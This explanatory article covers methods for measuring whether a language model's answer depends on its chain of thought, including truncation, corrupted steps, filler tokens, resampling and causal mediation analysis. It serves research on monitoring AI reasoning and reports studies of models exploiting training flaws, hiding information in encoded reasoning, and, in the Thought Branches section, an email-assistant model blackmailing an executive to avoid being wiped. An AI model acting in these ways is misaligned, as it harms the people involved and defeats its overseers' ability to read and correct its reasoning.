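# Measuring whether a model's answer depends on its chain-of-thought reasoning

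## What does it mean for an answer to depend on written reasoning?

Language models, which are programs that continue text, tend to answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The newest models write at length before answering without being prompted, because developers train them to do so by rewarding correct final answers. Sometimes the steps are a record of how the model reached its answer. In other cases the model would have given the same answer with different steps or none, and the two kinds of transcript can look identical. A model's reliance on its chain of thought is the degree to which its answer would change if the chain were different or absent.

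Much of the interest in reliance comes from people who read the reasoning to check on the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes automated monitors that scan a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data have often said so explicitly in their reasoning ("Let's hack"). Frontier developers already use such monitoring, as Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues note in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might work. On some tasks a model has to write its reasoning down to succeed, and on others it tends to do so anyway. The first reason is stronger, because a tendency can fade when training changes, whereas a computation that has to pass through the text leaves evidence there, though perhaps not evidence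 a reader can decipher. If the answer did not depend on the text, a harmless-looking text is weak evidence about why the model did what it did.

### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe the loop: the model outputs one token, the whole sequence so far goes back in as input, and the next token comes out. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A, as Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) do in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. C and A are then simply the earlier and later parts of one output. The probability of that output is a product with one factor per token, each conditional on the prompt and on everything the model has already written, as *CausalFlip* (2026) sets out. Grouping the factors leaves two:

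p(C, A | P) = p(C | P) × p(A | P, C)

Here p denotes probability under the model being studied, and the vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that the model writes this reasoning in response to this prompt. The second is the chance that it gives this answer, given the prompt and the reasoning.

The second factor is still conditioned on the prompt, P. When the model produces the first token of its answer, its input contains both the prompt and the reasoning, and it can draw on either. A token can depend on any token to its left, as Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) put it in *Correlation or Causation*. The order of the text therefore shows which tokens could have influenced the answer, but not which ones did.

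The dependence can be drawn as a graph with three nodes: the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A). One arrow runs from P to C, because the model writes its reasoning in response to the prompt. A second runs from C to A, and a third runs directly from P to A. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), Bao, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a given model on a given task may use only some of these arrows. Without the arrow from P to A, the graph is a chain, and the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. If the arrow from C to A is missing instead, the prompt is a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, neither of which influences the other, and the reasoning is an explanation of an answer the model reached some other way. With all three arrows, the graph is fully connected. Their remaining pattern, isolation, has no arrow into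 the answer, which is possible because they varied the wording of the instruction and held the question itself fixed. Real models mix these patterns. Fu and colleagues regard every language model as fully connected to some extent, which is a good reason to treat reliance on reasoning as a matter of degree.

The arrow from C to A can also hold for only the early part of a chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer at the end of each reasoning step. The model typically shifted from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer well before the reasoning ended, often within a single step. Later steps did not change the probability. Stopping the reasoning after the shift shortened the chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance, so a step can come immediately before the answer and contribute nothing to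 it.

### A fact and a product

A model can write out reasoning before answering either "What is the capital of Australia?" or "What is 73,918,264 × 58,203,917?" The answer to the first question probably doesn't depend on that reasoning, because the model can retrieve "Canberra" from its weights in a single pass through the network. Computing the product (4,302,332,502,640,088), by contrast, takes dozens of small multiplications, with carries that depend on earlier carries.

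That difference matters because of how transformers, the design behind nearly all current models, work. Each token comes from one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and within that pass information only moves upward. A result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text at some point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a limit on how much serial computation can happen without writing. For Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, the longest run of elementary operations between one token and the next is at most 4,490 in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. An elementary operation is something like adding two numbers, so anything resembling a thought takes many of them. *An Operationalization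 of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) worked out a related measure and found that it has grown only slowly in open-weight models over recent years.

How much multiplication a model can do under such a ceiling has to be measured, and it has changed over time. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traced the difficulty to long-range dependencies between digits. It also described a model that learned to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly without writing anything, after training in which the written steps were gradually removed. By mid-2026, general-purpose models could often do this without such training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 of them answer four-digit multiplications immediately, and accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. This is why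 the example above uses eight digits. Whether a model needs written reasoning therefore depends on both the model and the task, a point that *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) makes in general terms.

Broader surveys fit the contrast between the two questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from more than 100 papers and found that a chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and logic. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured a median gain of 0.7 percentage points on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. On competition mathematics, they found that a commercial flagship model gained 16.0 points over the answers it gave when they cut it off after a few words. Accuracy is only a rough guide to reliance,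 though, because a model can score the same with and without reasoning while getting different questions right.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer from a partial chain of thought. They also had a second language model, the text reader, predict the answer from the text alone. On a test made up largely of recall questions, the probes could often predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, near the start of the chain, long before the text reader could. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together. For another reasoning model, GPT-OSS, the gap between them was smaller on the science questions but did not disappear. A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it.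 Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, report that hidden states seem to encode later reasoning early, but that the written steps remain crucial when a task requires combining several results.

### Watching and intervening

Reading many transcripts would not settle whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Suppose that in a thousand transcripts, the reasoning about Australia's capital ends with "Canberra" and so does the answer. We would see this if the answer came from the reasoning, but also if the model had retrieved "Canberra" before writing a word and the prompt had produced both texts.

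An intervention is a deliberate change to the prompt, the reasoning or the model's access to either, made with everything else held fixed to see whether the answer changes. Causal notation marks an intervention with the word "do". The expression p(A | P, do(C = c′)) is the probability of the answer A, given the prompt P, when an experimenter replaces the model's own reasoning C with the text c′, whatever the model would have written by itself.

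Bao and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. When they replaced the numbers in its reasoning with random digits, its accuracy at multiplying two- and three-digit numbers fell from 45.4% to zero, and when they supplied correct working it rose to 63.8%. The model wrote the same sort of column-by-column reasoning when adding six- and nine-digit numbers, but changing that reasoning had little effect. Accuracy went from 78.2% to 76.4% with random digits and to 76.8% with correct working, so the model still got some sums wrong with the right working directly above the answer. Its addition depended more on the prompt, where a sentence suggesting a wrong total cut accuracy to 22.8%.

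Fu and colleagues found the same split in GPT-4, where scrambling the reasoning barely changed accuracy on addition (99.8% to 99.4%) but greatly reduced it on multiplication (81.6% to 4.0%). In DeepSeek-R1, however, scrambling the steps just before the answer reduced accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%. This drop doesn't establish whether R1 needed those steps to add, because a model that can add without them may still copy a wrong digit from them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether incorrect reasoning constrains what comes next. Both are forms of reliance, but measuring them requires different interventions.

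### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues name three properties that a chain of thought can have. It is *sufficient* if the chain alone is enough to determine the answer, so that someone who had never seen the prompt could work out what the model went on to say. It is *complete* if, once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to predicting the answer. And it is *necessary* if the model would not have given this answer without it. (Jia and colleagues phrase necessity more loosely, as any causal dependence of A on C, which would also cover R1 and its scrambled sums.)

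A chain can be sufficient to determine an answer without being necessary for the model to reach it. "Parliament sits in Canberra, so the capital is Canberra" determines the answer, but the model would have answered Canberra anyway. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme case by appending the correct answer to each question and training a model to write out the usual derivation regardless. They call this post-hoc reasoning, in which the model has its answer before the chain begins, or soon after, and works backward from it to produce the steps.

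Written reasoning can be necessary for an answer yet omit something that influenced it, which should worry anyone whose job is to read such reasoning. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model diagnosing a patient from laboratory values and personal details. The values are in unfamiliar units, so the model has to convert them in writing before it can make a diagnosis. The patient's age also influences the diagnosis, but the model uses it directly from the prompt in a single pass. The model needs the chain to reach its diagnosis, but someone reading the chain would not learn that age mattered.

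A chain can also be complete without being sufficient, though somewhat trivially. For example, a model asked to call a coin toss might write "I'll just pick one". This chain is complete because rereading the prompt wouldn't help anyone predict heads or tails, but it isn't sufficient because it doesn't determine which one the model will pick.

Sufficiency and completeness concern what the chain of thought reveals about the answer, and researchers can in principle estimate both from transcripts and probabilities. Necessity concerns whether the answer would have changed if the chain had been different, so measuring it requires intervening on the chain. A model can score high on sufficiency and completeness without using its written reasoning at all.

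### Neighbouring ideas

Faithfulness is broader than reliance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model, and they contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Reliance is one part of faithfulness, and it does not guarantee the rest. Liu and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning through a fixed codebook that swapped numerals and key words for other symbols. A model can rely heavily on text of that kind while its ordinary meaning misleads the reader. (The opposite case is awkward too: "I just know this one: Canberra" is a fair description of what happened, in a chain the model could have skipped.)

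Verbalisation is a narrower property, meaning that the chain explicitly mentions a factor that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test for it by planting hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that 12 open-weight models acknowledged influential hints at rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The example of the patient's age shows that a chain can be necessary for an answer yet fail to mention a factor that influenced it. Conversely, models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* often reasoned openly about a cue they could have followed without writing about it.

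Whether an answer depends on the reasoning is separate from whether the reasoning is correct. A model that makes a carrying error in a long multiplication and reports the resulting wrong product has relied on its reasoning as much as one that got everything right. Fu and colleagues point to sound chains of reasoning that end in wrong answers and faulty chains that end in right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use answer keys, because people need to understand a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

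### Entropy and divergence

An intervention can shift a model's probabilities a lot without changing its top answer, so many measures compare whole probability distributions. Two quantities are used most often.

Suppose a question has two options and the model, after reasoning, gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The surprise of an outcome with probability x is −log₂ x bits: 0.07 bits for the likely option and 4.32 for the unlikely one. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

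0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits

With two answer options, entropy ranges from zero, when the model is certain, to 1 bit, when it splits its probability evenly between them. Low entropy means the model is confident, whether or not its answer is correct.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For each option, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average using the first distribution as the weights. If the same model without its reasoning were split 0.5/0.5, the divergence of the first distribution from the second would be

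0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.71 bits

The KL divergence between the model's answer distributions with and without the reasoning is zero only when the two distributions match. Its value depends on the order of comparison. From an even split to 0.95/0.05 it is about 1.20 bits, and in the other direction it is about 0.71 bits. Comparing entropies is not a substitute, because entropy can stay the same when the answer changes. If removing the reasoning turned 0.95/0.05 into 0.05/0.95, the model would have reversed its answer and the KL divergence would be about 3.82 bits, but the entropy would be 0.29 bits both before and after.

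## What happens when the reasoning is cut short, corrupted or reworded?

A divergence compares two answer distributions, and an experimenter usually gets the second by tampering with the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tampered with it in four ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and many later tests are variations on theirs. They designed each test to rule out one way a chain of thought could mislead its reader. Passing all four would not prove that a chain was faithful, and they had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers.

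### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science (ARC Easy) to algebra word problems (AQuA). They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. After each chain, they asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave each option. The chains averaged four sentences, and each sentence counted as one step.

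Early answering tests for post-hoc reasoning. The experimenters cut the chain off after each sentence, starting with no sentences, and asked the model for its answer each time. If a chain has four sentences and the answer after the first already matches the answer after all four, the last three did not change it.

Adding mistakes is a second test for post-hoc reasoning. Another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the evaluated model continued the reasoning from there and answered. In one AQuA question, 30% of a fictional people own at least one television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the whole population owns at least four. When the inserted sentence changed the 24% to 20%, the model followed the altered text in its answer, calculating 6%, finding no such option and choosing 4.67%.

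An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in this test, because the model may have ignored the mistake or may have noticed and corrected it. A changed answer can also be misleading, because the model samples its continuation with some randomness and can reach a different answer even when the earlier reasoning contains no mistake. Regenerating from the same point without the mistake would show how often that happens.

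Paraphrasing is a test for encoded reasoning, meaning information in the punctuation or choice of words that the model can use and a human reader can't see. Another model reworded the first part of the chain without access to the question, and the evaluated model finished the reasoning. If a hidden code were responsible for the benefit of reasoning, rewording should have lowered accuracy. It made almost no difference on nearly all the tasks. (A code that survives rewording, such as one based on the order in which facts appear, would have escaped the test.)

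The fourth test checks whether a chain helps just by adding computation, since every extra token brings another pass through the network. Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with strings of dots, known as filler tokens, up to the length of the longest chain they had sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on two, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such strings in training.

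### The area over the curve

Early answering can be summarized by a single score, the area above a curve. The curve shows how often the model gives the same answer with the shortened chain as with the full one, plotted against the percentage of the chain it has seen. It always ends at 100%, because at that point the model has seen the full chain. The score is larger when answers keep changing until late in the chain.

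Suppose the chains have four sentences. The answer matches the final one 40% of the time with no reasoning, 40% after one sentence, 60% after two, 90% after three and 100% after four. The gaps above the curve are then 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Each sentence covers a quarter of the width, so joining the points with straight lines gives

¼ × (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.35

where each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring gaps. Chains of different lengths get separate curves, and the score for a task is the average of their areas, weighted by how common each length is. If half the chains had four sentences and scored 0.35, and the other half had three and scored 0.25, the task would score 0.30. The mistake test works the same way, with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis.

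Lanham and colleagues reported these scores for the eight tasks:

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Change with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (mixed exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | −4.7 |
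| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on the three school science sets, where the model had mostly decided on its answers before writing out its reasoning.

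LogiQA's early-answering score of 0.26 is second only to AQuA's, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. The reasoning changed many answers, but almost as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy, yet the early-answering score was as high as on MMLU, where reasoning helped.

Very different behaviour can also produce the same score. If the answer always became final 35% of the way through the chain, the score would be 0.35. It would also be 0.35 if the answer changed at the very end of 35% of the chains and never changed in the rest. Every answer depends on some of the reasoning in the first case, but most answers depend on none of it in the second. The curve distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth checking before quoting the area.

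### Dots and shuffled lines in newer models

These numbers come from one 2023 model that wrote about four sentences at a time. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answers more often on seven of the eight tasks. Today's reasoning models write far more, and at least one of the four results no longer holds in general.

The finding that filler does not improve a model's answers still looked solid in 2024 but no longer held by late 2025. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered directly. They also showed that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks, so the limitation did not have to be permanent. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without reasoning, and its accuracy rose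 from 45% to 51% when filler such as "1 2 3" came before the answer. Baherwani and colleagues had their 13 models answer after a count from 1 to 100. On four-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 70.6% to 77.9%, while GLM-5 did not benefit.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in open-weight models. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They then paired questions that had the same number to add but different facts, and copied the model's stored internal states at the dots from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from about 96th place among the possible next tokens to 11th, and the model gave it outright 13%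 of the time. The internal states at the dots therefore carried information about the particular question, although the dots themselves were the same every time.

Not every gain from filler comes from extra computation of this sort. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, filler still helped with multiplication when the filler tokens could not attend to the question. Filler usually helps much less than written reasoning does, but its effect still changes what a filler test can establish. A string of dots was a reasonable stand-in for no reasoning in the 2023 model, but in a newer model the dots may support some of the computation that the replaced chain would have supported. An answer that stays the same after the swap may therefore still have needed the extra tokens.

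A more recent kind of tampering keeps the reasoning and changes its order. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three open-weight models write their usual reasoning and then answer from a scrambled copy of it. They had to make the models answer immediately, because DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the mathematics problems without its original chain when it could write new reasoning. Shuffling the lines changed accuracy on competition mathematics by no more than one point for any model. On programming problems, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.6 points, so their claim that accuracy drops by less than half a point across all subjects is too strong.

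In mathematics, the models depended almost completely on the text of their reasoning. With no chain and no chance to write a new one, they solved between 0% and 4% of the problems. But they didn't need the lines in order, partly because a finished chain usually contains the answer. When Chen and colleagues blanked out every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, or to 71.3% with the lines shuffled as well. Shuffling a finished chain therefore largely tests whether the model can find a result it has already worked out, not whether it could have worked the result out in a different order.

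### One step at a time

A score for a whole chain doesn't identify the steps that matter. The simplest way to find them is to delete one sentence at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests 16 models this way. On school mathematics, GPT-5.4 changed its answer after 8.8% of deletions and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after 87.5%.

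The figure for o4-mini may be unreliable. On a sentiment task with only two possible answers, the model gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time when it saw a single sentence of its reasoning, whereas random guessing would match about half the time. The scoring probably failed to recognise many of o4-mini's answers and counted them as changes. Low figures can also mislead when the reasoning is redundant. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may not change the answer, even though deleting both would.

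Counting changed answers also misses any shift in confidence that leaves the top answer in place. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure confidence with a score called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Their margin, LD, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its best competitor, divided by a constant S that reflects how widely the model's logits usually spread. They put an error into one step ("15 × 2 = 32"), remove everything after that step and compute the margin again:

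NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score of zero means the edit had no effect on the margin. When the model was right to begin with, a score above 100 means a wrong answer has overtaken the correct one. A negative score means the edit made the model more confident in the correct answer.

Dividing by the clean margin makes scores comparable across models with different logit scales, but when that margin is small, a trivial change in the logits produces a very large score. Ye and colleagues introduce S to make the models comparable, but S divides every term in the formula, so it cancels out.

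Ye and colleagues tested three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.7, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 96.1 and Gemma-2-9B scored 61.5. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, where all three were at least 99% accurate, Llama scored 20.6, DeepSeek 84.3 and Gemma −52.5. Gemma's negative score shows that the chain of thought was affecting its confidence in an unhelpful direction, since a model that ignored its chain would score close to zero. The score therefore doesn't support Ye and colleagues' reading of it as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

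The design also makes two edits at once, corrupting one step and removing the steps after it. A low score can mean that the model didn't need the corrupted step or, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, that the steps before it were already enough. A high score is also ambiguous, because the missing steps may matter more than the error. This affects their best-known result, a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, beyond which steps supposedly contribute little. They define the horizon as the position with the highest average score. For two of the three models on the logic puzzles, that position was the last of 16 steps, so no steps came after it.

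Tutek and colleagues (2025) edited the model instead of the text. They trained the network to lose the information in one reasoning step, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as unlearning in weight space, and then checked whether the answer changed. If a chain contains the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", deleting the sentence probably won't change the answer, because the model can retrieve the fact again, but unlearning the fact should. A changed answer would be evidence that the model uses the fact, which bears on faithfulness, but not that it got the fact by reading its own reasoning. Step unlearning can therefore give a high score to a chain that the model does not rely on. It also requires access to the weights, and training one fact away can damage related facts.

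### Text the model would not have written

Cutting, corrupting, deleting or shuffling the reasoning leaves the model with text that it would probably never have produced. In the notation introduced earlier, these tests measure p(A | P, do(C = c′)). This probability is well defined even when c′ is a row of dots or a calculation with a wrong digit. But it describes how the model behaves in a situation that hardly ever arises, whereas reliance is supposed to be about how the model ordinarily uses its reasoning.

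Strange text could distort a measurement in either direction. The answer may change because the input is unlike anything in training, which is how Lanham and colleagues explained why replacing the reasoning with dots slightly hurt performance. Or the model may notice the edit and give the answer it would have given anyway. Basu and Chakraborty's proof for their deletion measure assumes that the model treats the shortened chain as genuine, and they say that the estimate is biased if it doesn't. Ye and colleagues discard edits that make the text much less probable under the model. That removes the worst cases, but an error can be plausible English and still be one that this model would never make.

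Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured the distortion. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that the executive is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote some of these sentences by hand and took others from different models or from the same model's other chains. They got the rest by running the evaluated model repeatedly from the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the right meaning.

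The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences had much more and in some cases eliminated it. The model continued as if the sentence weren't there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own. Unnatural edits had made the reasoning look less influential than it was. But content may explain part of the difference, because a sentence the model writes on the spot tends to be about the plan at hand, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear in any chain of reasoning.

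On mathematics problems the pattern reversed, with the model ignoring 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Even the direction of the error varies with the task, so there is no general rule for correcting a score based on edited text.

### Resampling from the model itself

Letting the model write c′ avoids this problem. To test the fifth sentence of a chain, an experimenter keeps the first four and has the model continue from there many times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original fifth, and others begin with a different idea. All of them are text that the model itself produces in response to this prompt.

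Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Anchors* to find the sentences with the most influence on the answer, and it picked out sentences that make a plan or turn back from one. In the follow-up, Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations per sentence and used an automatic comparison of meaning to select those whose first sentence differed from the original. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is a KL divergence between two sets of final answers:

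importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A | a different sentence at i) ‖ p(A | Sᵢ) ]

If the model blackmails someone in 80% of the runs that keep the sentence and 50% of the runs that replace it, the sentence's importance is about 0.32 bits.

Once the earlier text is fixed, only chance decides which sentence comes next, so the comparison works like a randomised experiment. A simple correlation would give a very different result. Macar and colleagues also studied a model that screens résumés, and found that chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but that the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the outcome.

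Models often repair their own reasoning, which makes it harder to measure whether an answer depends on a particular idea. If resampling removes an idea from the fifth sentence, the model may bring it up again in the eighth, and the answer will stay the same even if the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore count the rounds of resampling needed before an idea stops coming back, and call this number the idea's resilience. They also compute a stricter importance score using only the runs where the idea never reappears.

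In the blackmail scenario, every type of sentence looked about equally important under the basic score. Under the stricter score, sentences that set out a plan stood out as more important, while declarations such as "My primary goal is survival" had a negligible effect of 0.001 to 0.003. Those declarations were also the easiest to remove, typically disappearing within one to four rounds. They were not what led to the blackmail, although a person reading the transcripts would naturally have taken them as the motive. Macar and colleagues point out that this does not rule out a concern for survival somewhere in the network.

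Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain with 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations. It can also understate a step's importance when the model has no real alternatives. In a long multiplication, a competent model will write the same partial product nearly every time, and if one sample leaves it out, the model will probably compute it a line later. Few or no runs will then truly lack the step, so a step the model needs may get a low score. For such steps, forcing a wrong digit into the text is more informative than resampling, even though the model would never have written that digit.

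## How is the effect of the question separated from the effect of the reasoning?

Forcing a wrong digit into a chain of thought changes the reasoning but not the question. If the answer changes, the reasoning influenced it, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the model took straight from the question. Measuring both effects requires a second question, so that researchers can change the question while keeping the reasoning, and change the reasoning while keeping the question. Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis. The question is the treatment, the answer is the outcome, and the reasoning is the mediator, a variable that passes on part of the treatment's effect.

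### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined the quantities that researchers now apply to language models. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin may also affect the disease, so the drug can influence recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

Let p(i, j) be the probability that a language model gives answer A after reading question i followed by reasoning j. Question 0 is the starting point, question 1 is the alternative, and reasoning j is what the model writes for question j.

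| Effect | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Total | p(1, 1) − p(0, 0) | each question with its own reasoning |
| Controlled direct | p(1, c) − p(0, c) | the two questions, each followed by a reasoning text c that the experimenter picks |
| Natural direct | p(1, 0) − p(0, 0) | the two questions, each followed by reasoning 0 |
| Natural indirect | p(0, 1) − p(0, 0) | the two reasoning texts, each after question 0 |

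The controlled and natural direct effects can differ a lot. Pearl imagines a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when on the drug. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is positive. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because isolating one would require blocking the direct path, and fixing the mediator blocks only the indirect path.

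Natural effects are hard to estimate in people, since a doctor would have to observe the same patient both on and off a drug. They are easy to estimate in a language model, because an experimenter can run both questions, save both reasoning texts and pair either question with either text. The answer probabilities depend only on the text in the model's context, so no hidden factor can influence both the reasoning and the answer, as can happen in medical studies.

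A model usually writes different reasoning each time it runs, and the natural effects are then averages over the texts c that it might write:

natural direct effect = Σ p(c | P₀) × [p(A | P₁, c) − p(A | P₀, c)]

natural indirect effect = Σ [p(c | P₁) − p(c | P₀)] × p(A | P₀, c)

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice an experimenter samples some for each question and takes the mean.

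### A worked example

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, paired the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" with the same question about Neptune. The reasoning for the first describes a sea god and a fire god, and the reasoning for the second describes two sea gods. Suppose a model writes one fixed text for each question and answers "no" with these probabilities:

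| | Vulcan reasoning | Neptune reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan question | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Neptune question | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If the Vulcan question is question 0, switching to Neptune and letting the model write new reasoning lowers the probability of "no" from 0.95 to 0.10, a total effect of −0.85. Switching only the question lowers it to 0.60, so the natural direct effect is −0.35. Switching only the reasoning lowers it to 0.55, so the natural indirect effect is −0.40.

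Those two effects add up to −0.75, which leaves −0.10 unexplained. The missing part is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the question depends on which reasoning follows it. Switching to the Neptune question lowers the probability by 0.35 when the reasoning is about Vulcan, but by 0.45 when it is about Neptune. The difference between the two is the interaction:

(0.10 − 0.55) − (0.60 − 0.95) = −0.10

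The interaction of −0.10 can be assigned to either route by convention. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse switch. Switching from the Neptune question back to the Vulcan question, while keeping the Neptune reasoning, raises the probability by 0.45, and −0.40 − 0.45 = −0.85. This formula counts the interaction as part of the direct route. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a different split that Robins and Greenland had proposed in 1992. They used the natural direct effect, which they called the "pure direct effect", and a "total indirect effect", which is the effect of changing the reasoning after the question has changed. Here the total indirect effect is −0.50, and −0.35 − 0.50 = −0.85.

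In this example, the choice of convention changes which route appears larger. The direct effect is 0.45 and the indirect effect is 0.40 under the first split, but they are 0.35 and 0.50 under the second. A claim that a model relies more on its reasoning than on the question therefore means little unless the interaction is small or the researchers publish all four probabilities.

### Accuracy after a swap

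Paul and colleagues applied mediation analysis to a dozen models of the time, using 500 yes-or-no questions that require combining facts (StrategyQA), 300 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 175 questions about cause and effect. They changed the numbers in the mathematics problems. For the other two tasks, GPT-4 rewrote each question so that its answer would change, and the researchers removed bad rewrites by hand.

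They measured effects in accuracy, subtracting the model's accuracy after a swap from its accuracy before. A positive number is therefore a loss of accuracy, the reverse of Pearl's sign. For the two largest models, which wrote their own reasoning, the results in percentage points were:

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2% | 15.3 | 9.1 |
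| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5% | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1% | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Cause and effect | ChatGPT | 58.8% | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Cause and effect | GPT-4 | 72.5% | 29.1 | 48.0 |

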